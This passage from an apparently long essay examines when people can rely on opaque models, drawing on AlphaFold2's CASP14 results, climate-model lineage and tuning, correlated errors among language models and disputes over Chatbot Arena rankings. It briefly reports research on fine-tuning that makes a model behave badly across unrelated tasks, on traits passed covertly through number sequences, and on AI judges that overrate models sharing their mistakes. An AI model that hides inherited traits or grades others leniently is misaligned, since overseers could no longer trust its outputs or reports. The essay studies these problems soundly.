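If 70% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction scores 89.5. Biologists treat a score above about 90 as close to experimental accuracy.

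Predictions rarely scored that high before the 2020 round, CASP14, in which AlphaFold2's did so on most targets. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, a specialist's account written just after the conference, reports that AlphaFold2 gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets and that the organisers had tried to find difficult ones. Perrakis and Sixma (2021), both structural biologists, write in *AI revolutions in biology* that most of their colleagues had not expected to see this in their lifetimes.

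Nobody had to inspect the network's weights to learn this. The test also helped guard against shortcuts that ordinary test scores can miss, because the targets were new and a program that had only memorised the archive would have done badly on the hard ones.

A test of this size still cannot rule out rare failures. A program that fails on 3% of proteins would have about a one in twenty chance of completing 97 independent trials without failing. The targets also don't represent all proteins, since they include only those that some laboratory has managed to measure.

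Ortmann concludes that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting anyone to understand it. They need compelling evidence that it is reliable in the relevant context, and trustworthy researchers who tested it adequately. The accountable people in his account are those who test the system. The organisers of CASP fully understand where the structures came from, who saw them and how the scores were calculated, so they can take informed responsibility for the test in the sense Koskinen requires. Scientists have good grounds to rely on AlphaFold2 for the kind of prediction that CASP tested, even if Koskinen's third step is true.

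Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, reply to Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for understanding, which they regard as a separate aim of science. A community that could only look answers up would have difficulty noticing when the system went wrong. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) accepts that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, though most of its predictions are never tested experimentally, and that such knowledge can be strongly opaque. On this account, the knowledge belongs to the scientific community and depends on how the community uses the program.

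Scoring predictions still involves value judgements. A score averaged over a whole protein gives little weight to an error at the spot where a drug would bind, so the choice of score partly determines which mistakes count. Biologists chose GDT_TS openly and can argue about it, which is better than a threshold hidden in a network's weights. But a high score does not show that a prediction is good enough for designing drugs. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites problems with where AlphaFold3, the successor program, placed small molecules in 74 structures of a family of receptors. The paper also warns of errors that the program's confidence scores do not show.

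### When nobody holds the answers

CASP works because it tests entries against experimentally determined protein structures that competitors cannot see, and because the people who hold those structures did not build the entries. It also depends on a great deal of earlier work. *The physics-AI dialogue in drug design* estimates that replacing the Protein Data Bank would cost around 20 billion dollars, and public money paid for most of the data.

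Biologists also knew enough about proteins to interpret the results. AlphaFold attaches a confidence score from 0 to 100 to each part of a prediction, and users commonly treat 70 as the minimum for a high-confidence region. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, so a low score there may reflect a real feature of the protein. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that such background knowledge makes the program usable, and that without it, it may be impossible to work reliably with a generative model.

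Weather forecasts can also be checked against the weather that follows, but the outputs of many other AI systems can't be checked this way. If a language model drafts advice on an unsettled point of law, good lawyers may disagree about whether it is right, and a court may never rule on it. If a model estimates how a financial system would behave in a crisis unlike any before, the estimate can't be checked until the crisis happens, which is too late to help.

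In other cases an answer exists but takes a lot of work to get. Someone who asks a model to summarise 500 articles could check the summary by reading all 500, but they asked the model so they wouldn't have to. Checking a sample would reveal a high rate of error but would probably miss one badly misread article, even if the conclusion depended on it.

People have to rely much more on what the developer tells them when no outsider can test a model well. AlphaFold2's accuracy was independently assessed at CASP14, so nobody had to take DeepMind's word for it. But a hospital or ministry that buys a general-purpose model for work that is hard to grade may have little to go on besides the company's claims, which again raises Koskinen's question about who can answer for the system.

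### What a company can answer for

*Foundation models for research* recommends reserving trust for people and the organisations they work in, and speaking only of relying on models, so that it stays clear who is responsible. Heidari and Mohseni similarly argue that AI systems have no reputation to lose and that a community cannot sanction them as it does its members, though it can hold their developers to account.

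Scholars disagree about whether an organisation can itself be trusted or only the people in it. Koskinen notes that social epistemologists disagree about whether groups are even agents. For a large model, there are practical reasons to hold both the organisation and particular people accountable. Hundreds of people may have worked on the model, and the engineer who chose the training data may have left by the time a fault appears, but the company is still there to correct the fault or pay for the damage. However, a company acts only through its staff, and unless particular people have to sign for particular decisions, everyone can blame someone else.

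A company can say what data it used, what it tested, which tests went badly and what it changed afterwards, even though it cannot say why the model produced each output. The developers of Caruana's pneumonia network, for example, did not need to understand every weight to ask doctors whether the records reflected how hospitals treat people with asthma. If they had skipped that step, the network's opacity would not have excused them. Peters makes the same point about training in general. Developers choose the data, attack the model to find its weaknesses, remove features that distort its outputs and train it again, so they can answer for those choices even if some uncertainty about the model remains.

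Such answers justify belief only if a false one is likely to be exposed. A scientist who fakes data risks being caught when colleagues ask for the records or fail to reproduce the result. A company that describes its own tests is much less likely to be caught in a falsehood if nobody outside can see the records or repeat the tests. The company may be honest, but outsiders have little evidence either way. Koskinen could set secrecy aside because she was asking whether anyone understands the system, but secrecy matters a great deal when the question is whether outsiders can check a company's account.

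The AlphaFold programs show that outsiders have some power to demand evidence. In 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold2's method, and a University of Washington laboratory published a similar program. The company was less open with AlphaFold3. *The physics-AI dialogue in drug design* reports that a journal published the work without freely available code, against its own editorial policy, on the grounds that the research was privately funded and the public could still use the program as a service. The code came out about six months later under a restrictive licence. According to *Scientific slop*, the release followed pressure from researchers, who objected that they could not reproduce results if a company controlled the program.

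These researchers had leverage because DeepMind wanted to publish in a scientific journal. The editors could have refused the paper until the code was available, but chose not to. A company that sells a model directly to customers doesn't need a journal's approval, and it can skip any test it expects to do badly on. Customers can switch to another supplier, and the law may impose duties, but neither automatically gives outsiders access to the test records. Peters proposes that independent auditing bodies check what developers do, but concedes that these bodies may not yet have the power that scientific communities have over their members.

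## What does a shared history of code and methods add?

Winsberg's point that techniques earn credentials through use also applies to whole programs. Modelling groups seldom write a large model from scratch. They reuse code, data and methods from earlier models, which make up the new model's lineage. If those earlier models did well for decades, people have some reason to believe the new one's results even before anyone tests it. The strength of that reason depends on what the builders kept and what they changed.

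### Climate models with common ancestors

A climate model combines sub-models of the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice that interact as the simulation runs. A group that wants its own climate model can take another centre's atmosphere code, combine it with a different ocean model and release the result under a new name. Several European climate models, including EC-Earth, use the atmosphere code behind ECMWF's weather forecasts. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado publishes the code of its models, and groups in Norway, Italy, China and Taiwan have built on it.

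Reuse helps expose faults, because each group runs the code for its own purposes and examines its own part of the world most closely. New Zealand's climate model, for example, is closely related to the British one. Its developers set out to reduce errors over the Southern Ocean that a British team might have treated as less urgent.

Modellers also learn how a shared component behaves. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1990 formula for how fast ice crystals fall, which American, German and French centres all adopted. The paper compares four models that use the formula. In each, making the crystals fall faster left fewer ice clouds, so the planet absorbed more sunlight and also lost more heat to space. A group that adopts the formula today knows roughly what will happen if it changes the fall speed.

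However, wide use is only weak evidence of quality. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022 draft, published 2023), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, find that code spreads mainly when it is public or easy to license. Canadian and Russian modellers keep their code private, and hardly anyone else uses it, whatever its merits. The flawed random-number generators that Imbert described were also widely used. Kuma and his co-authors add that how well a model simulates past and present climate does not fully indicate how well it will project future change, so even a long record of good results leaves the most important use partly untested.

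### Entrenched choices

Lenhard and Winsberg argued in 2010 that modellers cannot trace a climate model's successes and failures to particular parts, partly because of the model's history. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their reasoning before criticising it. Their reasoning starts with how sub-models interact. A cloud scheme changes the temperature, which changes the winds, which change the clouds, so the output is not a sum of separate contributions. Modellers also build each new sub-model to work with the ones already in place, often using kludges that improve the whole model by whatever measures matter at the time. Later code comes to depend on those kludges, which makes them hard to undo. The philosopher William Wimsatt calls this "generative entrenchment".

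If Lenhard and Winsberg are right, lineage is weaker evidence than it seems. A good record would apply to the whole combination, so a group that took only the atmosphere code could not assume that the record also applied to its own model.

As evidence, they point to the early projects that compared climate models. The organisers had hoped to trace errors to particular sub-models, but they mostly postponed or abandoned that aim. O'Loughlin thinks this shows little about individual models, because the projects compared dozens of models that differed in many ways at once, and the people who knew how each one worked were scattered across many institutions.

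O'Loughlin also gives cases in which modellers did find the cause of a model's error. When new emissions data made NCAR's model too warm, its scientists ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the problem mainly to the way it produced clouds. Lenhard and Winsberg could reply that the cloud code was at fault only in combination with everything else. But he points out that this reply would work against any diagnosis, so no example could count against their view.

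A later investigation of climate sensitivity in the same NCAR model, CESM2, is an even clearer example. Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Earlier models in the line had sensitivities between 2 and 4°C, but CESM2's was above 5°C. CESM2 was better than its predecessor by many modern measures, and it reproduced twentieth-century warming well. *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2* (2022) describes how modellers tested it on the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. A lower-resolution version simulated an ice-age world 9°C colder than the preindustrial world, but physical traces of past temperatures suggest it was between 4.4 and 6.8°C colder.

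The modellers then put older cloud schemes back into the new model, one at a time. The old turbulence scheme made almost no difference, but either the old ice formation scheme or the old cloud physics brought the cooling within range. Looking more closely, they found an inappropriate cap on the number of ice crystals in clouds and a time step that was too long. After they removed the cap and shortened the step, the cooling was 6.4°C and the sensitivity fell from about 6°C to about 4°C.

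Modellers can sometimes trace a failure to a few lines of code, and lineage helps because they can compare a new model with its earlier versions. But CESM2's ancestry and its good scores on the present-day climate had given little warning of the problem, which became clear only when modellers ran the model under conditions very different from today's.

### Adjusting a model until it fits

Every climate model contains parameters whose values neither theory nor measurement determines. Modellers tune these parameters, adjusting them until the results match chosen observations. In a 2014 survey that Hourdin and colleagues report, 22 of 23 modelling centres said they tuned their models. The target they most often considered decisive was the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses. An imbalance of one watt per square metre typically changes a model's average temperature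 by 0.5 to 1.5°C. Clouds have a net cooling effect of about 20 watts per square metre, and measurements of it are uncertain by several watts. Modellers can therefore correct the balance with small changes to the cloud parameters without contradicting the measurements.

Some tuning is unavoidable, but it can make one error hide another. Hourdin and colleagues give an approximation that shows how. In simplified notation:

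warming ≈ F / R

F is the extra heating, in watts per square metre, from changes such as rising greenhouse gases. R is how much more heat the surface loses, to space or to the deep ocean, for each degree of warming. In an average model, F was about 1.7 in 2003 and R is about 2, so dividing F by R gives 0.85°C of warming. A more sensitive model might have an R of only 1.6. If it also exaggerates the cooling effect of aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, its F might be 1.36, which also gives 0.85°C, so both models match the past. But if the air later clears and greenhouse gases raise F to 4 in both, the first model warms by 2°C and the second by 2.5°C.

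Jeffrey Kiehl found signs of this pattern in 2007, when he compared a group of climate models and saw that the more sensitive ones tended to have weaker total heating. The pattern was less clear in later models. CESM2 may be another case, since its developers adjusted the effect of aerosols on clouds to match the twentieth-century record.

Modellers disagree about whether they should use that record in this way. Some want to save it as an independent test, while others think ignoring such a valuable observation would be wasteful. In the survey, 35% of centres rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive in developing their models, and 30% did not consider it at all. Developers who never tune to it directly still know how much warming was observed, and may stop adjusting a parameter once the match looks good. After finishing one model, scientists at an American laboratory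 found that they could have made its twentieth-century warming more realistic, but only by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size than observations support.

For years, readers could rarely find out which approach a centre had taken. The fifth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP5), in which centres around the world ran common experiments, did not require them to document how they had tuned their models. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that modellers saw tuning as tinkering that did not belong in a scientific paper, and that some may have feared helping people who reject climate projections. Without this documentation, nobody could tell whether a good match to the past was a successful prediction or the result of deliberate adjustment. They ask centres to describe their tuning strategy in the next phase, CMIP6, including whether they used the twentieth-century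 trend.

Tuning also supports part of Lenhard and Winsberg's case. When modellers replace a flawed sub-model with a better one, the old part's errors no longer offset errors elsewhere, and the whole model may fit observations less well. The more heavily a team has tuned the old version, the harder it is to show that the new part is an improvement. A heavily used model can keep a known flaw because its users have adjusted the rest of the model to compensate for it.

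### How alike relatives are

To find out how much these family ties affect results, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson traced the descent of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP. Few centres publish their source code, so the researchers relied on scientific papers, CMIP's records and the centres' websites. They mainly followed the code for atmospheric physics, because clouds are the largest source of disagreement about climate sensitivity. They defined a family by its oldest ancestor.

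The published version, Kuma et al. (2023), identifies 12 main families, two fewer than the draft. Any such count depends on judgement. For example, the NCAR and ECMWF lines have a common ancestor, but the draft counts them as separate families because they split in the 1980s and have both grown large. According to the draft, the three families with the most runs supplied about 70% of CMIP6 model runs, up from 52% in CMIP5.

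In CMIP6, all six models in the British Hadley Centre's family were more sensitive than average, and all five that descend from a model built at the University of California, Los Angeles, were less sensitive. But the NCAR and ECMWF families were spread widely around the average. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a climate service in Canada, explains in a summary of the study that each group retunes the components it borrows, so models with the same parts can behave differently. Common ancestry is therefore a reason to suspect common errors, but finding out how many errors related models share requires comparing them.

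An ordinary average gives a large family of models more influence simply because it has more members. Kuma and colleagues also calculated averages that gave each family equal weight, so the 17 NCAR-family models in their CMIP6 analysis together counted as much as the single Canadian model. A similar method divided the weight at each branch of the family tree. Before weighting, the average sensitivity was 0.47°C higher in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, and in the draft the branching method reduced that gap to 0.06°C. The published abstract says only that weighting can "partially reconcile" the two generations. According to the Consortium's summary, weighting lowered the CMIP6 average by about 0.25°C and barely changed the CMIP5 average, which would close roughly half the gap.

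Even if weighting closed the gap between the two generations completely, the weighted average could still be wrong, since both generations could be wrong by the same amount. In the draft, weighting also widened the gap in how strongly carbon dioxide heats the simulated climate. And if many groups copied a model because it was good, giving its descendants less weight discards those groups' judgement. But grouping models by code made the two generations differ less in their climate feedbacks, the processes that amplify or reduce warming, while grouping them by country or institution made them differ more. This suggests code matters more than where the builders worked.

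### What a new AI model takes from an old one

A neural network can descend from another model without containing any of its code. The AIFS, for example, may have learned some of the errors of physics-based models, because those models were partly used to produce its training data.

A company that builds a new language model can reuse its previous model's training text, training program, architecture (how the network's layers are arranged) and training recipe (choices such as how fast to adjust the weights). Once engineers have fixed a bug in the program or removed a batch of mislabelled examples, every later model benefits. If a recipe has already produced ten working networks, it will probably produce another.

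Test results carry over much less. If the company trains the new weights from a random start, results for the old model describe a different set of weights. As Duede noted, networks with equal test scores can behave very differently in use. Testers can use the old results to decide where to look, but they have to run the tests again.

The company may instead start from the old weights and train them further, which engineers call fine-tuning. The old record may not hold for the new model, even though it began as a copy of the old one. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a language model on a narrow task can make it behave badly across many unrelated ones. NCAR's modellers could put an old cloud scheme back and see what changed. A developer can restore all the old weights, but usually cannot pick out the part that handles contract law and restore only that.

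The dispute over twentieth-century warming also has a counterpart here. If a company has used the same benchmark to guide three generations of models, a high score is partly a result of tuning, and outsiders need to know that before they treat the benchmark as a test. But if the company's tests of earlier models correctly predicted how those models behaved in use, that is a reason to take its tests of the next one seriously, as long as it has kept the same standards.

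### Traits passed on through numbers

AI developers often train one model, the "student", on text written by another, the "teacher". The student can learn skills this way, but it can also pick up things nobody intended. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an example they called subliminal learning. They told a language model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. Then they fine-tuned a model with the same starting point, but without the instruction about cats, on the numbers the first model had produced. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, although its fine-tuning data never mentioned animals.

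In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They discarded lists containing anything besides numbers and separators, and generated more until each training set had 10,000 valid examples. They fine-tuned the students with LoRA, a method that reduces computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" determines how complex a change it can make.

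The effect was fragile. One of their models, Qwen, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it did so in 50.4% of answers with LoRA at rank 32, but in only 1% at rank 2 and about 10% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. The rank-32 student had trained with Qwen's usual prompt, and when the researchers left that prompt out, its rate fell to 12.9%.

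This makes subliminal learning an unlikely way for traits to spread widely by accident. But it still shows that inspecting training data is not always enough to rule out inheritance, since nobody reading those numbers would have found any reference to wolves. A tester who used the wrong system prompt could also have missed the trait.

Nief and colleagues could also look for the cause inside the network, much as NCAR's modellers did when they swapped cloud schemes. When they switched on the trained addition only where the model was processing the word "Qwen" in its instructions, most of the effect came back. They could not do the same for the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

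### Family trees that outsiders cannot see

Descent is easiest to study among openly shared models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examines 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. The study uses the family trees displayed on the site to trace which traits models share with their relatives and which ones change.

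A new model can also start from one model's weights and be trained on text written by another. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models that it had made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on text written by its own larger model, R1. A family tree that recorded only the weights would leave R1 out, although R1 shaped how the small models reason.

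Outsiders know about this case because DeepSeek described it. A company that sells access to a model and keeps its weights private does not have to say whether it trained the model from scratch or continued from an older one, or whether the training text included another company's outputs. The company may not fully know whether the text included such outputs, because text written by AI models is now common on the web.

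Testing a model from outside may not reveal its ancestry either. In 2020, Remmers and colleagues tried to work out the descent of a set of water-flow models from their outputs alone. They could not reconstruct the full family tree, even though they had built the models themselves and knew how they were related. Language models produce much richer output, which might reveal more. But Kuma, Bender and Jönsson could map the ancestry of climate models mainly because the builders had recorded where their code came from. A hospital that asks two companies' models for a second opinion usually has no such record, so it cannot tell whether the models are closely related.

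## What does agreement between models show?

A hospital that gets the same answer from two models has more reason to believe it if the models are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make the same error in the other more likely. Durán and Formanek rely on this idea when they count robustness as one source of support for a simulation. Climate scientists have compared their models systematically for decades, and their experience shows how strongly agreement can support a result and how it can mislead.

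### How climate scientists compare their models

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) is the largest coordinated effort in climate modelling. *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project works and what its organisers plan for the seventh phase, now under way.

Every participating centre has to run a fixed set of basic experiments, which show how its model behaves under simple, standard conditions. In one, modellers suddenly quadruple the carbon dioxide in the simulated air and see how the climate responds. Centres can then choose from further experiments that 40 research communities have designed around particular questions, such as how sea ice changed between the last two ice ages. CMIP also recommends common input data on greenhouse gases, sunlight and volcanic eruptions. If two models use these data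 and still disagree about the twentieth century, the cause is probably in the models and not in the inputs.

The modelling centres publish their output in a shared archive. For CMIP7, more than 30 centres expect to contribute over five million gigabytes. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, stress that the archive lets researchers explore ideas without running a climate model. Many of the people who examine a model's results therefore had no part in building it and have no reason to protect it. A drawback is that the centres do most of the work while the analysts get the credit for the resulting papers.

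CMIP7 includes a short list of priority experiments for the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In May 2026 the organisers expected the first data by summer and recommended that centres publish more by the end of the year. Centres must also document their models in a standard form, and a new open tool lets researchers quickly compare the output with observations.

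### The hot models

Before CMIP6, the IPCC mainly based its projections on the average and spread of all the models, as if each were an independent and equally good estimate. Climate scientists call this "model democracy". They knew the models were not really independent, but nobody had found a better method that worked in general. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), model democracy gave reasonable results largely because the models' range of climate sensitivity happened to match the range that other evidence supported.

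In CMIP6 the two ranges diverged. About 27% of the new models were more sensitive than any model in CMIP5, and 18% of all the new models, including CESM2, warmed by more than 5°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. In a 2020 review, Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence from recent warming, the distant past and the physics of individual processes, and estimated that the sensitivity was probably between 2.6 and 4.1°C. Schmidt and Hausfather add in *Hot models and assessed warming* that the hot models matched the historical temperature record poorly, although they might do well on other measures.

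In response, the IPCC made its sixth assessment the first to build temperature projections explicitly from both model runs and observations, as its *Future Global Climate* explains. The assessors averaged the results of three studies that had weighted models by how well they reproduced past warming. They then combined this average with results from a much simpler model that they had set to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. Depending on the emissions scenario, the resulting projections for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7°C cooler than the plain CMIP6 average.

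Past warming is an imperfect test for this purpose because developers may have tuned a model to match it. CESM2's developers had tuned it to historical trends, according to RealClimate (2021), a blog by climate scientists. The ice-age test that exposed CESM2's fault did not have this weakness.

In the Carbon Brief article, scientists recommended keeping the hot models because they are useful for studying unlikely but very damaging outcomes. They suggested that researchers who need the most likely outcome could leave out models whose warming is implausibly fast or slow. This reproduces the IPCC's global projections but excludes 40% of the models, some of which may be good at simulating things that have little to do with a model's sensitivity, such as drought in the south-west of North America. Alternatively, researchers can keep every model and compare them at the same level of warming, such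 as 2°C, whatever year each reaches it. *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in Nature, urged climate researchers to follow the IPCC in weighting models by how well they reproduce other evidence.

A vote among the models could not have revealed this problem. Assessors could correct the average only because they had evidence from outside the models.

### Does agreement confirm a result?

Philosophers were arguing about agreement between models long before the hot models appeared. The biologist Richard Levins defended relying on it in 1966. Ecologists have to simplify, so Levins proposed that they study a problem with several models that simplify it differently. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*), meaning that if all the models give the same result, it probably does not depend on any one simplification.

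In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) rejected the method. According to Lloyd's *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2014), their central objection is that comparing models with one another involves no data, so it cannot confirm anything about the world. The philosopher Jim Woodward allowed that the inference works if the set of models is complete and includes a true one, but scientists can rarely count on that.

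Climate scientists have nevertheless continued to use the argument. Lloyd cites a survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles using agreement between models as a reason for confidence. She thinks this confidence can be justified, but only if the models share what she calls a causal core, such as the equations for how greenhouse gases absorb and emit heat. Independent evidence must also support both that core and the assumptions that differ from model to model, and the result on which the models agree must match observations.

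Lloyd's example is the warming of the late twentieth century, which appeared in all 58 runs of 14 models that included greenhouse gases. The models handled clouds and other details differently, and scientists had separate evidence for many of those details, so the warming did not seem to depend on one group's choices. She concludes that the agreement, together with the other evidence, supports the claim that greenhouse gases caused the warming. This answers Orzack and Sober's objection, since data support the models' assumptions as well as their shared result.

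She does not claim that climate models are independent in the way that some measurements are. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin arrived at Avogadro's number, which links the mass of a substance to its number of molecules, by thirteen different methods. The methods had different possible sources of error, so it would have been a remarkable coincidence for them all to be wrong by the same amount. Many climate models are variants of one another, so it would be much less surprising if they shared an error.

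*When Climate Models Agree* (Parker 2011) asks whether agreement among models is strong evidence that their shared prediction is true. Suppose two dozen models agree that, if emissions follow a certain path, the 2090s will be more than 2°C warmer than the 1890s. This would be strong evidence if the models covered the plausible possibilities so thoroughly that at least one of them was likely to be right, or if the models would probably not have agreed had the prediction been false. In findings she calls "disappointing", Parker concludes that climate scientists cannot show that either condition holds. They work with whichever models the centres happen to have built, and nobody knows how far the plausible possibilities extend beyond them.

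Parker and Lloyd disagree less than they seem to, because Lloyd is mainly concerned with what caused past warming and Parker with whether a particular prediction is true. CMIP6 supports both views. The models correctly showed that greenhouse gases warm the planet, which physics supports independently, but their average was too warm because the amount of warming depends heavily on clouds, where the independent evidence is weaker. In reply to this literature, the philosopher Corey Dethier argues that the problem is using agreement as a measure, and he thinks scientists can learn more from the same models in other ways. The IPCC's weighting is arguably one of those ways, since it took into account how far each model was from the observations rather than only counting how many models agreed.

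### What thirty related models are worth

In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped climate models by how similar their simulated temperatures and rainfall were. Models were strongly alike if they came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmosphere code or were successive versions of one model. These similarities, like the model families that Kuma and his co-authors traced, mean that the number of models overstates the amount of evidence.

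A simple formula shows by how much. Suppose n models estimate the same quantity, and their errors are typically equally large and average out to zero. Let σ² be the variance of each model's error, a standard measure of how large the errors tend to be, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two models. When r is 0 the errors are unrelated, and when it is 1 they are identical. The variance of the error in the models' average is then

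σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For m independent models it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would do as well as the n related ones:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 30 models and a correlation of 0.3, m is 30/9.7, or about 3. If each model is typically wrong by 1°C, the average of 30 independent models would typically be wrong by about 0.18°C, but the average of these 30 would be wrong by about 0.57°C. Building more models of the same kind hardly helps, because m cannot exceed 1/r, which here is 3.3. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would raise m to nearly 8 without adding any models.

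The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. Real models are not equally accurate, and closely related models have more strongly correlated errors than distantly related ones. The correlation is also hard to estimate for a prediction about 2100, because nobody knows the errors yet.

The formula also leaves out any error that all the models share. If every model is 1°C too warm because it omits the same process, their average is 1°C too warm, however many models there are. The models may share an error like this in the Pacific. Dunne and colleagues report that in recent decades the western tropical Pacific has warmed strongly while the east has cooled slightly. On average, the models produce the opposite pattern, and the observed trends are at the edge of the CMIP6 range or outside it. Someone who looked only at the models would have taken their agreement as a reason for confidence.

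### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI's nearest counterparts to CMIP are public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and leaderboards, which rank models by their results. Some leaderboards also publish each model's answer to every question, so outsiders can see whether models fail in the same way.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. They used data from two leaderboards. Stanford University's had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and Hugging Face's had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions. On the Stanford leaderboard, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard,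 where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related.

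Random choice is a low baseline, however. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so human students who took the test separately would also share many mistakes. The answer key may also contain errors. Where it does, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong, which could account for some of the extra agreement among the most accurate ones. The 60% figure is also not a correlation, so it cannot replace r in the formula.

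Shared mistakes still limit the value of a second opinion. Fifteen models that were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a majority vote of 15 real models on questions about Colombian law. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user could not have known which model to believe.

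Sometimes no model has the right answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 language models on about 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of these questions, all 37 gave the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did.

Correlated mistakes also affect tests in which one model grades another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. The judges often overrated models from their own company even more.

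The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of that difference is reasonable, since competent recruiters would also agree that certain applicants are unsuitable. But an applicant whom the models misjudge may be rejected by every firm for the same mistaken reason.

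### Picking the best score

Chatbot Arena, a leading leaderboard since 2023, ranks models by visitors' votes, without an answer key. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with a statistical method that adjusts for the strength of each model's opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

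In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model that did very well. The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the version that Meta had released to the public and published more than 2,000 of the contests for people to examine.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went well beyond one entry. The researchers analysed about two million contests between 243 models from 42 providers. Companies could test several versions privately and publish only one score. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

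Selecting the best of several scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on who happened to vote. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

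Arena, as the operators now call themselves, replied that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a company can exploit noise by choosing its best score. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what the margins in the experiment imply. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average.

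The operators had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and reported in one place a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but in another a gain of about 50 points from twenty. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assume. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It also said that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any company could submit several versions.

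Another dispute was about training data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about 20% of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. When they trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that the benchmark has only 500 fixed questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters.

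Willison thought the operators' first response missed the most interesting point, which was that letting companies quietly drop their weaker scores gives them a reason to game the system and tells the public less about how good they are at building models. New votes can remove luck from the published score, but the public still can't see the scores a company chose not to publish.

### What AI comparisons lack

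AI benchmarks share some of CMIP's strengths. On the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, all the models answered the same questions and outsiders could download the answers. But the researchers could not find out the size or architecture of many of the commercial models, so they could properly study the causes of shared mistakes only among open models. CMIP, by contrast, requires its centres to describe their models as well as publish the output.

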